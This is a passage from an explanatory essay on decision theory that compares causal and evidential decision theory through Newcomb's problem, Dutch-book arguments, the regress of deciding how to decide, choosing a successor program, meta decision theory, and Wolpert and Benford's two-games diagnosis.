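These probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more of containing $3. Buying that box has an expected gain of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. CDT therefore recommends buying a box, since buying nothing has an expected gain of $0.

But whichever box you buy, the seller has probably predicted your choice. The box costs $1 and contains $3 with probability 0.25, so you lose 25 cents on average. EDT conditions on the purchase, so its expected value for buying a box reflects this loss, and it recommends buying nothing.

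A causal decision theorist might object that this loss is only an expected one, and that how to calculate expectations is itself in dispute. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer with a version in which the loss is certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale if you pay her 20 cents. You know that you will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy a box. On Monday you treat that purchase like any other future event, so you expect it to cost you 25 cents, and you pay the 20 cents to avoid it. Refusing both offers would have cost you nothing, but you can't bind yourself on Monday to refuse on Tuesday.

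A follower of EDT who knew that it would switch to CDT on Tuesday would also pay, so the problem is what CDT recommends on Tuesday rather than how the agent reasons on Monday. Abram Demski's forum post *Dutch-Booking CDT* claims more generally that an agent can be exploited when its causal expectations differ from EDT's conditional ones. Demski did not work out exactly which problems this covers, and he later replaced the argument with another version.

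### How causal decision theorists can reply

The seller needs to predict the buyer only slightly better than chance. This answers one of the replies Oesterheld and Conitzer consider, that nobody could predict a follower of CDT well enough. If the seller is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box instead of $3. A buyer who follows CDT then expects to gain at least 5 cents but actually loses 5.5 cents on average. People are predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic program, a seller who has its source code can predict it perfectly.

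The buyer could toss a coin that the seller can't predict, and would then gain 50 cents on average. However, CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to buying the box that looks better. The seller can also watch the buyer and empty both boxes if she sees a coin toss. Tossing the coin would then cause a loss, so a follower of CDT would choose a box without tossing a coin, and the original argument applies.

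A causal decision theorist could also say that CDT was never meant for such cases. This reply is awkward because the case closely resembles Newcomb's problem, the usual example of where CDT and EDT differ.

A better reply is to accept the purchase and defend it. On Tuesday, the contents of the boxes are fixed, and the buyer estimates that at least one of them is worth $1.50 or more. The buyer's view on Monday is no longer relevant. CDT recommends paying to commit yourself to one box before Newcomb's predictor examines you, and taking both boxes afterwards. Few decision theorists regard this change as a serious fault. EDT's recommendation changes in the same way when the boxes are transparent.

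Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that in those cases something happens between the two decisions. Either the predictor finishes examining you or you see the money. Between Monday and Tuesday, the only change is that Tuesday's choice has become the current one. This is a good answer if an agent's choices at different times should fit together. Philosophers who accept what Brian Hedden calls *time-slice rationality* deny that they should. They treat you on Monday and you on Tuesday more or less as two decision-makers, each of whom can be rational even if together they waste 20 cents.

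One could instead modify CDT. Requiring the choice to be ratifiable doesn't help unless the buyer can randomise unpredictably, because otherwise no option is ratifiable. A buyer who is confident of buying box one will prefer box two, and a buyer who is confident of buying neither will expect both to be full. Another modification is to have the agent follow on Tuesday whatever plan it would have committed to on Monday. The agent then avoids the 20-cent payment, but still buys a box when the boxes are the only offer. This modification also makes the answer to Newcomb's problem depend on trivial facts. If you decided whether to eat a peppermint the day before the predictor examined you, you should take one box, because one-boxing was the best plan at the time of that decision. Without that earlier decision, you might be required to take two.

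The most promising modification gives the agent a set of probability distributions instead of one. In some of them box one is probably empty, and in others box two is. If the agent judges each act by the distribution that is worst for that act, both purchases look like losing bets, so it buys nothing. In Newcomb's problem the agent still takes both boxes, because two-boxing is $1,000 better under every distribution. The loss on the $1 boxes is therefore strong evidence against CDT with a single probability distribution, but an agent can avoid that loss and still two-box.

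Switching to EDT also avoids this loss, but Conitzer himself published a Dutch book against EDT in 2015. It uses the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss determines whether experimenters wake a woman once or twice, and she can't remember an earlier awakening.

### "Winning isn't enough"

In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue that rejecting every decision theory whose followers lose would still leave far too many theories to choose from. The $1 boxes might seem to support this method. Clifton and DiGiovanni wrote the forum post partly because they often heard that one could choose between CDT, EDT and logical decision theories by seeing which gets the most utility. They consider four possible meanings of "winning".

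The most modest ground for a decision theory is that it avoids *dominated strategies*, a term Clifton and DiGiovanni use loosely for any course of action that is certain to turn out worse than another. According to them, sure-loss arguments and representation theorems show only that if you avoid such strategies, your behaviour matches that of *some* expected utility maximiser. These results don't determine which probabilities to start from or require you to calculate expected utility. An agent with a set of probability distributions can also avoid sure losses by rejecting any plan that is worse than some alternative under every distribution, and choosing freely among the rest.

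Winning could also mean doing well in the long run. Some methods provably approach the best achievable results if you use them often enough. But the proofs assume that you see how each attempt turned out and can always try again. Clifton and DiGiovanni, who work on AI safety, point out that nobody gets repeated attempts at preventing an irreversible catastrophe.

A third meaning is having a good track record. Past success is useful evidence only if whatever produced it is still at work. Trusting your gut may work for judging people but fail for picking stocks. You therefore need beliefs about why a method succeeded. If you defend those beliefs by the track record of the way you formed them, you face the same question about that track record, which is the kind of regress that Hume's problem of induction produces.

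Finally, people say that a theory wins when it gives the answer that already seemed right. Clifton and DiGiovanni object that if acts are judged by their consequences, the feeling that an act is correct can't be the standard. This seems too quick, since an intuition about a case might be evidence about which general principle is true, even for someone who cares only about consequences. A more practical problem with intuitions is that the two sides don't share them.

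Schwarz's cases illustrate this. In one, you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you will never face such a situation again. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay, while Yudkowsky and Soares think paying is irrational because people who are known to refuse rarely get blackmailed. In another, you know that having children would make you miserable, but you have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If that theory recommended against having children, you probably wouldn't exist. You would rather be miserable than not exist, so the theory recommends having children. Schwarz considers this a clear failure of the theory. A defender could reply that you owe your existence to the policy, but Schwarz thinks that kind of reason is irrelevant once you exist.

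Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that we also need principles whose appeal doesn't rest on performance. One example is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. Another is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when you have no reason to favour any of them.

Several readers objected in the comments. One knew nobody who thought avoiding dominated strategies was enough to decide what to do, and complained that the post attacked unnamed opponents. The reply was that people often argue for norms of rationality this way, though citations would have helped. Another reader thought "winning" was broad enough to include fitting the evidence and taking good advice, so no further principles were needed. But if "winning" covers every principle someone might want, it can't help them choose between those principles.

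A more interesting objection was that an agent's choice can affect which situations arise. An agent that reliably leaves the $1,000 behind in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem will usually see $1 million in the other box, so a strategy that looks dominated in the payoff table can win. On this view, talk of winning is a reminder to ask which rows and columns of the table could really occur. This is a reasonable question, but a causal decision theorist who can see what is in the boxes will reply that their contents are already settled.

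One commenter also objected to the alternative that Clifton and DiGiovanni find attractive, in which an agent rejects dominated plans and uses a secondary rule to choose among the rest. Suppose A is better than B under every distribution, neither is comparable with C, and the secondary rule ranks B first, C second and A last. If only B and C are available, the agent chooses B. If A is also available, B is dominated, so the agent rejects it and chooses C. Adding an option the agent doesn't choose has switched its choice from B to C, which is strange.

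### Four views about what follows

*Realism* about decision theory is the view that one decision theory is correct, and a realist can grant that there is no neutral proof of which one. Similarly, nobody can prove to a determined sceptic that the future will resemble the past, but few people conclude that there is no fact about whether the sun will rise. The realist adds that arguments can make a theory more plausible without compelling its opponents to accept it. Schwarz, for example, tries to weaken the case for functional decision theory by offering another explanation of why refusing blackmail or cooperating seems wise.

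Schwarz's explanation is that having different desires, rather than a different decision theory, often leads to better outcomes. Suppose you and your clone are under arrest. You each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten. A selfish follower of CDT confesses. But if you care as much about your clone's sentence as your own, you want to minimise the total. If the clone stays silent, your silence makes the total two years instead of ten, and if the clone confesses, the total is ten either way, so you can follow CDT and stay silent. This doesn't help with Newcomb's problem, where Schwarz's caring agent would still take both boxes, but he thinks such problems hardly ever occur.

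Realism has more trouble explaining how we could find out which theory is correct, since careful people have opposite intuitions about the cases where the theories disagree. *Pluralism* avoids this by denying that there is a single answer. In *Decision-Theoretic Pluralism*, Bales (2018) argues that rational permissibility is indeterminate, and that CDT and EDT are each one way of making it precise. The word "tall" is similar. We could draw the line at 180 or 185 centimetres, so a person of 182 centimetres is neither definitely tall nor definitely not tall. CDT and EDT agree in ordinary decisions, so those have a definite answer, but they disagree in Newcomb's problem, where neither choice is definitely permissible or definitely forbidden. This would explain why each side finds its own answer obvious and can't persuade the other.

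Pluralists still have to say what to do when the two theories disagree. If you may do whatever at least one theory permits, you may take one box or two in Newcomb's problem, but you may also buy one of the $1 boxes. If you may do only what both permit, you have no permissible choice in Newcomb's problem. Pluralism also isn't neutral, because a committed two-boxer thinks that EDT is wrong about what is rational. They would reject it as a way of making "rational" precise, just as they would reject 120 centimetres as a cutoff for "tall".

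Terence Horgan titled a 1985 essay "Newcomb's Problem: A Stalemate". A realist can accept that description too, since it is a claim about the arguments. The case for a stalemate is clearest if both sides agree to do whatever *would* make them richest, because they can still disagree about whether you would get a million if you took one box. If we hold the contents of the box fixed, the answer depends on what is already there. If we instead hold the predictor's reliability fixed and suppose that the forecast would have been different, you would get a million. *On Functional Decision Theory* credits Horgan with pointing out this "backtracking" reading, and Schwarz accepts that it can be available when the predictor is very reliable, though he finds the other more natural. Even if English allows both readings, that does not tell us which one to use when choosing. Each side can defend its reading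 only by appealing to the kind of dependence it already thinks matters.

On the remaining view, choosing a decision theory is like choosing values. A one-boxer and a two-boxer can agree about the predictor's accuracy, the conditional probabilities, what the act can cause and what each group will win, so neither seems to have missed a fact. They differ in whether they want their choice to improve on whatever is already in the box or to be the one that usually goes with winning a million. The forum post on anti-realism discussed earlier reached a similar conclusion by arguing that "better" has many meanings.

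This doesn't make the choice arbitrary. Clifton and DiGiovanni compare it to ethics, where people who doubt that there are moral facts still reflect on their principles and sometimes give them up after seeing what they imply. Similarly, someone might abandon CDT after thinking about the $1 boxes, or EDT after thinking about the chewing-gum case.

But the comparison with values needs care, because one-boxers and two-boxers both want money from the boxes. Joyce argues that CDT and EDT differ only about the standpoint from which to evaluate an act, and aren't rival theories of value. If he is right, the choice between them resembles a choice between moral principles more than a difference in taste. One-boxers leave the extra $1,000 even though they want money, so a two-boxer can't change their minds by pointing out that $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000.

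## Using a decision theory to choose a decision theory

If axioms and cases don't settle which decision theory to use, an agent might treat the question as another decision and adopt whichever theory it would be best to have. This leads to the regress described earlier, because an agent using CDT would compare theories by what adopting them would cause, while an agent using EDT would compare them by what adopting them would be evidence for. David Lewis described a similar problem about rules for learning from evidence in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). He imagined consumer magazines that ranked consumer magazines, so you had to know which one to read to find out which one to read.

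### How the regress might end

The agent could stop at some level and use a theory it has not chosen. It could reason in a circle, as when a theory recommends itself. The regress could go on forever, which may be acceptable if a reason only has to exist at every level and nobody has to work through every reason. Or the regress could reach a fixed point, a level above which the answer no longer changes.

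Economists came to this regress by considering the effort that thinking takes. Savage pointed out in 1967 that someone who bets on a remote digit of π has to compute that digit to comply fully with expected utility theory, even if the computing costs more than the prize. The obvious remedy is to weigh the cost of computing against the benefit, but the weighing also takes thought.

Gilbert Ryle used a regress of this kind in 1949 to attack the idea that an act is intelligent only if it was intelligently planned, since the planning would then need intelligent planning of its own. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, replies that an infinite regress isn't absurd in itself. He calls a regress harmless if it converges, most naturally when the recommended decision is the same from some level upwards.

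Whether the regress converges depends on the costs. Suppose exact calculation would earn you $100 and a rule of thumb $90. If thinking is free, you should calculate. If calculating costs $20 and using the rule of thumb costs $1, the rule of thumb is better, because it leaves you with $89 instead of $80. But if finding this out costs another $12, you end up with $77, and you would have done better to calculate straight away. Mongin, who had studied the regress with Bernard Walliser in 1988, shows in a general model that accounting for costs can change which decision is best. He takes the regress as a significant argument that optimising isn't always rational.

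Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, is more hopeful. In an example based on his, you can take either $100 or a bet that pays $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. You could test the number before choosing. You may not know whether your calculator can do the test, so you could first look for a better method in a book, but you may not know which book to buy. Each way of reducing your uncertainty is a new option with its own uncertainty, which you could also try to reduce. Lipman asks whether some set of options includes every way to reduce the agent's uncertainty about the options in that set.

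Lipman proves that such a set exists, but adding a first level of options, then a second, and so on doesn't generally produce it. A procedure might run a computation from the first level, then one that appears only at the second, then one that appears only at the third, and continue this way forever, so that it belongs to none of the finite levels. Lipman therefore extends the construction beyond the finite levels, using transfinite numbers, and shows that the set eventually stops growing. He assumes that a single computation can't settle too many aspects of the agent's uncertainty (though the limit may be infinite), and that adding new options doesn't change how the agent views the old ones.

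The economist, not the agent in Lipman's model, goes through these levels to describe everything the agent could do. The proof doesn't provide a way to write that description down. Once the set of options is complete, Lipman thinks we must assume that the agent takes the one that looks best to it, because the set already includes every way of thinking further.

In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014), Lin asks what makes it rational for people to stop deliberating after finitely many steps, as they do. His answer is roughly that you may act once further deliberation is no longer clearly better than one of the available acts. Someone choosing between two similar brands of soap can stop almost immediately, while someone choosing a surgeon may have good reason to continue.

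These accounts explain how an agent with limited time can reasonably stop thinking, but they don't help much in choosing between CDT and EDT. Lipman's agent takes the option that looks best, and Lin's compares acting with thinking further. If a predictor is involved, CDT and EDT can disagree about which option looks best and about whether to think further. Lipman's model also assumes that the probabilities of the states of the world don't depend on which option the agent chooses. A one-boxer will reject that assumption if the predictor's forecast counts as a state.

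### Choosing a successor

Suppose an agent who follows CDT can decide on Monday which program will make its choice in Newcomb's problem on Friday. The predictor is 99% accurate and will examine the program on Wednesday. Installing a program that takes one box makes the million likely, so on Monday the agent expects $990,000 from a one-boxing program and $11,000 from a two-boxing one. It would pay up to $979,000 to have the one-boxing program.

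If the predictor made its forecast on Sunday, the agent's choice on Monday can't affect what is in the box. A two-boxing program then gets $1,000 more than a one-boxing program whatever the forecast was, so the agent keeps two-boxing.

A follower of CDT who may face both kinds of predictor would therefore install a program that takes one box if the forecast comes after the installation and two boxes if it came before. Forum writers call this program "Son of CDT". It can treat two equally accurate predictors differently because one made its forecast a day earlier. The program also has to keep to this rule. If it could rewrite itself by causal reasoning on Thursday, it would switch to two-boxing, and a good predictor would have foreseen this on Wednesday.

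An EDT agent's choice of program depends less on when the forecast was made than on what the agent has learned. If the predictor has already made its forecast but the boxes are still closed, installing a one-boxing program is good evidence that the predictor foresaw one-boxing, so the agent installs it. Once the agent has seen the million, it installs a two-boxing program, just as it takes both boxes in the transparent version.

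A follower of EDT who can choose a program before seeing the boxes will want one that takes a single box even after seeing what is inside. This would solve the problem described earlier, in which a follower of EDT pays $100,000 to avoid being shown the contents. With the new program, the follower could see the contents for free and still expect about $990,000.

An agent that follows functional decision theory would install one-boxing in all of these cases, because it chooses as if it were setting the output that the predictor has foreseen. The table shows what each agent would install at different times.

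| Theory the agent follows | Forecast still to come | Forecast made, boxes closed | Forecast made, million in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Two-boxing |
| EDT | One-boxing | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
| Functional decision theory | One-boxing | One-boxing | One-boxing |

Logical decision theories look best here, which is why Yudkowsky claims that their followers have no reason to rewrite themselves. But this depends on which problems the agent expects. An agent that follows timeless decision theory should replace it if it is going to meet the predictor described earlier, which leaves the opaque box empty for followers of that theory. Someone could design such a problem for any theory, so no theory that chooses successors by their results will recommend itself in every case, unless its defenders can exclude these problems as unfair.

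### Does it matter whether a theory recommends itself?

Causal decision theorists can accept the whole table. They think it can be rational to acquire a disposition to take one box and still irrational to act on it. Similarly, someone who wants to fall asleep may do better by not trying to, but this doesn't show that they were wrong to want sleep.

Lewis's work on inductive methods gives a more general reason to care about self-recommendation. An inductive method specifies how strongly to believe a hypothesis given the evidence, and you can also use it to estimate how accurate various methods are. Lewis calls a method *immodest* if using it to estimate accuracy ranks no rival above it. He thinks you should require a method to be immodest, because if you trust one that ranks a rival higher, you should switch to the rival, so your trust in the original isn't stable.

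Immodesty isn't enough to justify a decision theory, however. Lewis borrows the example of a fortune-teller who tests whether crystal-gazing is reliable by looking into her crystal ball, where she sees the answer "Yes". A decision rule can pass such a test just as easily. A rule that forbids its own replacement will recommend keeping itself, but it might be terrible for every other decision.

To see how much the requirement excludes, Lewis applied it to a family of methods studied by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Suppose you have examined s things, of which sᵢ belong to kind i, and there are k kinds altogether. The probability that the next thing belongs to kind i is

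(sᵢ + λ/k) / (s + λ),

where λ controls how cautious the method is. If you have drawn five balls from an urn containing red and black ones, and four were red, the probability of red on the next draw is 80% with λ = 0, about 71% with λ = 2 and 56% with λ = 20. With two kinds, λ = 2 gives Laplace's rule from the discussion of learning.

Lewis measured accuracy by the average squared error of a method's estimates of how common each kind is. By this measure, exactly one value of λ gives an immodest method for any given sample. If the sample is empty or contains only one kind, that value is 0. After a single red ball, the method with λ = 0 assigns probability 1 to the next ball being red. Lewis thought nobody should trust this method, but he kept the requirement of immodesty and suggested changing the measure of accuracy or considering more methods.

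Stephen Spielman proposed ignoring how accurate a method would be in circumstances that the evidence rules out. Lewis's reply, *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974), reports Spielman's proof that every method in Carnap's family is then immodest on any evidence, meaning that it recommends itself. Requiring a method to recommend itself therefore excludes none of these methods if accuracy is estimated in Spielman's way. Under another way of estimating accuracy, the requirement sometimes leaves only an unreasonable method.

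If we ask which rule gives the best act for the choice the agent faces now, CDT's formula always favours the act CDT recommends, and EDT's formula does the same for EDT. Each theory passes by its own formula, so the test can't help us choose between them. If we instead ask which program the agent should install before a forecast, CDT fails. But this test measures how useful it is to have a program, not whether the program recommends the right act.

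Lewis's argument for switching doesn't carry over to that second test. An inductive method that favours a rival estimates that the rival's answers are closer to the truth, but a follower of CDT who installs one-boxing needn't think that one-boxing is the right choice on Friday. If somebody offered you a million dollars to take a pill that would make you believe the earth is flat, taking it might be sensible, but that wouldn't be evidence that the earth is flat. CDT's failure to recommend itself is therefore weak evidence that it is false, though it is a good reason not to build an agent that will always follow CDT.

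### Weighing the theories by their stakes

An agent who can't rule out either theory could take both into account. William MacAskill (2013), posting as wdmacaskill in *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem*, proposed treating uncertainty about decision theories much like uncertainty about the world. If c is the agent's credence (its degree of belief) in EDT and the rest of its credence is in CDT, the value of an act is

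V(A) = c × EU(A by EDT) + (1 − c) × EU(A by CDT).

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, EDT favours one-boxing by $979,000 and CDT favours two-boxing by $1,000. If we weight these amounts by a credence of c in EDT and 1 − c in CDT, one-boxing is better when c × 979,000 > (1 − c) × 1,000, which is true whenever c is above about 0.1%. Someone who is 99% confident in CDT and 1% confident in EDT should therefore take one box.

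The result changes if the visible box contains more money. If the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box when it foresees one-boxing, the credence needed for one-boxing is the amount in the visible box divided by $980,000.

| Money in the visible box | EDT favours one-boxing by | CDT favours two-boxing by | Credence in EDT needed for one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $979,000 | $1,000 | 0.1% |
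| $100,000 | $880,000 | $100,000 | 10.2% |
| $500,000 | $480,000 | $500,000 | 51.0% |
| $900,000 | $80,000 | $900,000 | 91.8% |

MacAskill thinks our intuitions follow a similar pattern. He says that changing the amounts in the boxes can make it clear that we should take one box, or clear that we should take both. In one of his cases, a visible box contains a wish that will save a million terminally ill children. An opaque box contains an identical wish and a stick of chewing gum if the predictor foresaw one-boxing, and is empty otherwise. With a perfect predictor, EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, for the sake of the gum. MacAskill thinks this recommendation is clearly wrong, and that a small doubt about EDT explains why.

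Yudkowsky answered in the comments that doubt about the predictor explains it just as well, and he seems to be right about this case. If the predictor is 99% accurate, a follower of EDT expects to save about 990,000 children by taking one box and 1,010,000 by taking both, so EDT itself recommends two-boxing. The $900,000 row of the table is a better test because EDT recommends one-boxing there even with a 99% accurate predictor.

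If MacAskill is right about the intuitions, some arguments for EDT lose force, because a case in which CDT seems to give the wrong answer may show only that we should have a little credence in EDT. The argument from winnings is also awkward for an evidentialist who is unsure about EDT, because someone with 50% credence in each theory should take both boxes in the $900,000 case, although two-boxers average $910,000 and one-boxers average $990,000.

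MacAskill says that comparing CDT with EDT is easy, so one can average their verdicts. Both theories do assign the same utility to the same amount of money. But multiplying all of CDT's expected utilities by 1,000 would change none of its recommendations. With EDT's figures unchanged, this would raise the credence in EDT needed for one-boxing in the original problem from 0.1% to about 50.5%. Neither theory by itself determines how serious a mistake by its standard is compared with a mistake by the other's. A causal decision theorist may add that the $979,000 isn't at stake, since no choice available on Friday could cause the agent to gain it.

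On MacAskill's shared scale, even a tiny credence in EDT can decide the choice if enough money is at stake. If the opaque box might hold a billion dollars instead of a million, a credence in EDT of about one in a million is enough for one-boxing. Yudkowsky objected that almost anyone who used the method would be vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises a reward so enormous that handing over your wallet seems worthwhile even if the stranger is very unlikely to deliver. MacAskill replied that this is a general problem for taking such uncertainty into account, and that someone who solves it with a bound in ordinary decisions should also use one in decisions between theories.

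### The regress one level up

Averaging is disputed, and an agent could instead follow whichever theory it considers most probable. An agent with 10% credence in EDT and 90% in CDT would take one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem if it averaged, and two if it followed the more probable theory. MacAskill also distinguishes a causal version of his theory from an evidential one. An agent unsure which of these rules to follow needs another rule to decide, so the regress arises again. MacAskill accepts this but argues that the regress isn't vicious.

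Nozick gave both CDT and EDT some weight because he thought each has some authority over what we should do. The weights don't represent doubt about which theory is true, so no regress arises, as one commenter on MacAskill's post observed. But the weights still need a justification, and a committed follower of CDT would give EDT a weight of zero.

Sometimes the regress has a fixed point. Suppose a bet has an equal chance of paying $0 or $960, and you have 50% credence in each of two rules for valuing it. One rule values the bet at its average payoff, $480. The other is cautious and values it at $240, halfway between the average payoff and the worst. You are unsure which value is right, so you apply the same two rules to those values, and then to the results.

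| Level | Averaging rule | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $480 | $240 |
| 2 | $360 | $300 |
| 3 | $330 | $315 |
| 4 | $322.50 | $318.75 |

The gap shrinks by three quarters at each level, and both values approach $320. If someone offers you a sure $320 instead of the bet, the averaging rule favours the bet at every level in the table, while the cautious rule favours the sure payment. Their recommendations would differ at every finite level, but a short proof shows that the bet and the payment are equally good.

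This kind of convergence is guaranteed under certain conditions. The agent must consider finitely many rules, and each rule must give a value for every act in every case. Small changes in a rule's inputs must produce only small changes in its output. The agent must use the same rules with the same weights at every level and measure all values on one scale. If the values at one level differ, each value at the next level must lie strictly between the lowest and the highest of them.

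Without the conditions about small changes and using the same rules at every level, the range might shrink towards, say, $300 to $340 and never get narrower than that at any finite level. But as in Lipman's construction, the agent can then consider rules for handling the remaining range, and continue into the transfinite levels. The range still closes eventually if the other conditions hold.

Requiring every rule to compromise excludes some familiar rules, such as judging an act by its worst possible result. Suppose you give that rule 1% credence at every level, and averaging 99%. Averaging values a bet with a 99% chance of $1,000,000 and a 1% chance of nothing at $990,000, while the worst-case rule values it at $0. At the next level, averaging these two values gives 99% of $990,000, or $980,100, and the worst-case rule still gives $0. Repeating this eventually brings the value below any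 positive amount, so you should prefer a certain $1 to the bet. That is hard to believe if you are 99% confident in averaging. If you also give some credence to judging acts by their best possible result, the range of values never shrinks.

The need for a single scale also causes trouble. Suppose there is a 42/47 chance that act B is better than act A by 1 and a 5/47 chance that A is better than B by 9. You have 42/47 credence in averaging and 5/47 in a rule that averages the square roots of how far each result exceeds the worst available. A is better by 3/47 under averaging, and B is better by 27/47 under the square-root rule. If we multiply both differences by 47/3, we get the original problem with A and B exchanged. If we rescale this way at every level, the preference switches forever. One can forbid the rescaling, or reject the square-root rule because its comparisons with averaging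 change when we count in cents instead of dollars, but both replies assume there is a common scale to preserve.

The convergence result was designed for disputes about risk and assumes that the probability of each state doesn't depend on the act, so it doesn't cover the disagreement between CDT and EDT. One could try to extend it by starting from the two theories' values for one-boxing and two-boxing. Even if this worked, the fixed point would depend on the agent's initial credence in each theory. Someone certain of CDT would take both boxes, while someone with a little doubt might take one. An undecided agent could use the calculation to choose, but it wouldn't give a committed two-boxer a reason to doubt CDT.

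*Metanormative regress* (2024) tries to stop the regress by arguing that at least one norm applies to every agent, whatever the agent believes about it. In an earlier version of the argument, the norm roughly requires agents to act on their best judgement of what they ought to do. An agent who follows such a norm can act without being certain of any higher-order rule. But someone who rejects the norm will say that the regress has stopped at an assumption, and two people who accept the norm can still disagree about how many boxes to take.

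## Two arguments that Newcomb's problem is badly posed

If no argument can show which theory is right about Newcomb's problem, the problem itself may be defective. Philosophers call it a *no-box* view to hold that neither choice is right because the problem is defective. On such a view, neither one-boxing nor two-boxing counts for or against a decision theory. *Newcomb’s Hidden Regress* (Maitzen and Wilson 2003) defends a no-box view by arguing that nobody can understand the problem. *What does Newcomb’s paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford 2010) makes the milder complaint that the usual story mixes up two games, each of which has a clear answer.

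### Two games in one story

The physicist Gregory Benford worked with Newcomb and often discussed the problem with him. Newcomb said he would take only the opaque box rather than fight a God-like being. Wolpert and Benford describe the problem with two variables, your choice y and the prediction g. The *joint distribution*, P(y, g), gives the probability of each of the four combinations of y and g.

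A *Bayes net* is a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which, together with the probabilities for each variable. With two variables, there are two ways to split the joint distribution into factors:

- P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)
- P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

The two sides disagree about which factor you control and which the predictor controls, not about the algebra, since both equations are true of any joint distribution. Wolpert and Benford illustrate this with two imaginary players, Fearful and Realist.

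Fearful uses the first equation. The predictor sets P(g | y), which is its accuracy for each choice, and Fearful sets P(y). Let p be the probability that Fearful takes one box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about each act, Fearful's average payoff is

$990,000 × p + $11,000 × (1 − p).

This is highest when p is 1, so Fearful takes one box.

Realist uses the second equation. The predictor has already made its forecast and Realist doesn't know what it is, so Realist assumes that P(y | g) is the same for both forecasts. The predictor sets only P(g). Let q be the probability that it foresaw one-boxing, and let p again be the probability of taking one box. Realist's average payoff is

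$1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p).

Realist can't affect q, so the best value of p is 0, and Realist takes both boxes.

| | Fearful's game | Realist's game |
|---|---|---|
| You control | The probability of each choice | The probability of each choice, whatever the forecast |
| The predictor controls | Its accuracy for each choice | The probability of each forecast |
| Best choice | One box | Both boxes |

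Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's problem creates no conflict between dominance and expected utility. Realist and Fearful both maximise expected utility, but dominance reasoning works only in Realist's game, because in Fearful's game taking both boxes instead of one lowers the probability of the million from 0.99 to 0.01. Schwarz's similar diagnosis, described earlier, was that the two camps require different kinds of independence between states and acts.

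### Why nobody can play both games

Suppose you take one box with probability 3/4 whatever the forecast, as Realist thinks you can. If the predictor predicts one-boxing with probability q, it is right with probability q when you take one box and with probability 1 − q when you take both. For it to be 99% accurate about both acts, q and 1 − q would both have to equal 0.99, which is impossible because they sum to 1. The predictor can be equally accurate about both acts only if its accuracy is 50%.

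The argument doesn't apply if you are certain to take one box, or certain to take both, because the predictor's accuracy about the other act then makes no difference. But if the predictor is 99% accurate, the probability that the million is there must be 0.99 if you are certain to take one box and 0.01 if you are certain to take both. Your choice therefore fixes the probability of each forecast, which Realist assumed it couldn't do.

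In a longer version of the paper, also called *What does Newcomb’s Paradox Teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford look for other ways to merge the games. If both players may use strategies from either game, some pairs of strategies contradict each other. The same happens if you have Realist's powers and the predictor has its powers from Fearful's game. If you have Fearful's powers and the predictor has its powers from Realist's game, the result is Realist's game again.

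They also mention a variant in which you choose which game to play. With a perfect predictor, Fearful's game is worth $1,000,000, and Realist's is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000. You should therefore choose Realist's game only if q is above 0.999. (Wolpert and Benford recommend taking both boxes in Fearful's game as well, but this must be a slip, because it would pay only $1,000.)

### Accuracy and the order of events

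The proof works for any accuracy above 50%, so Wolpert and Benford call the usual assumption that the predictor is perfect a red herring. In the longer version, they say the payoffs are irrelevant too. Both claims are true of the conflict between the two games, but accuracy and payoffs still affect what Fearful should do. With the usual amounts, Fearful should take both boxes if the accuracy is below 50.05%.

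Raising the visible prize to $990,000 has the same effect even if the predictor is 99% accurate. Fearful then expects $990,000 from one box and $1,000,000 from both, so Fearful and Realist make the same choice. The two games are still incompatible, but nobody would find the story paradoxical, so the incompatibility can't be the whole explanation of the paradox.

Wolpert and Benford also make the surprising claim that the paradox is *time-reversal invariant*, meaning it is unchanged if the prediction comes after the choice. Time does not appear in their equations. Suppose you choose in secret on Friday, and on Saturday, before filling the opaque box, the predictor tries to find out what you chose. Fearful expects the predictor to observe the choice accurately, while Realist expects to hide it so well that the predictor can only guess. Wolpert and Benford think the conflict between the two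 players' assumptions is more obvious in this version.

But a follower of CDT would treat the two versions differently. If the predictor fills the box on Saturday after observing your choice, your choice causes the million to be there, so CDT recommends one-boxing. If it filled the box on Thursday, CDT recommends two-boxing. The equations are the same in both cases because they leave out the direction of causation, which a causal decision theorist thinks you need to know.

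### Does choosing a diagram settle the dispute?

Wolpert and Benford say that their solution needs only probability theory and the standard axioms of utility, rather than controversial notions like causality. But their footnotes say that the choice causally influences the forecast in Fearful's net, and that the two are causally independent in Realist's. They add that in an ordinary game with Fearful's structure, the predictor would move after seeing the choice, which the rules of Newcomb's problem forbid.

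Neither description fits the decision theorists very well. A follower of EDT can take one box without thinking that the choice influences the forecast. A follower of CDT can take both boxes and still accept that the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. Realist can't accept those accuracy figures if both choices have nonzero probability, because Realist's choice carries no information about the forecast.

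The usual story suggests a third diagram, in which the player's disposition influences both the forecast and the choice. Suppose half of all players are disposed to take one box and half to take both. The predictor always detects the disposition, and each player acts on it 99% of the time. The predictor is then right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, although no arrow connects the forecast to the choice.

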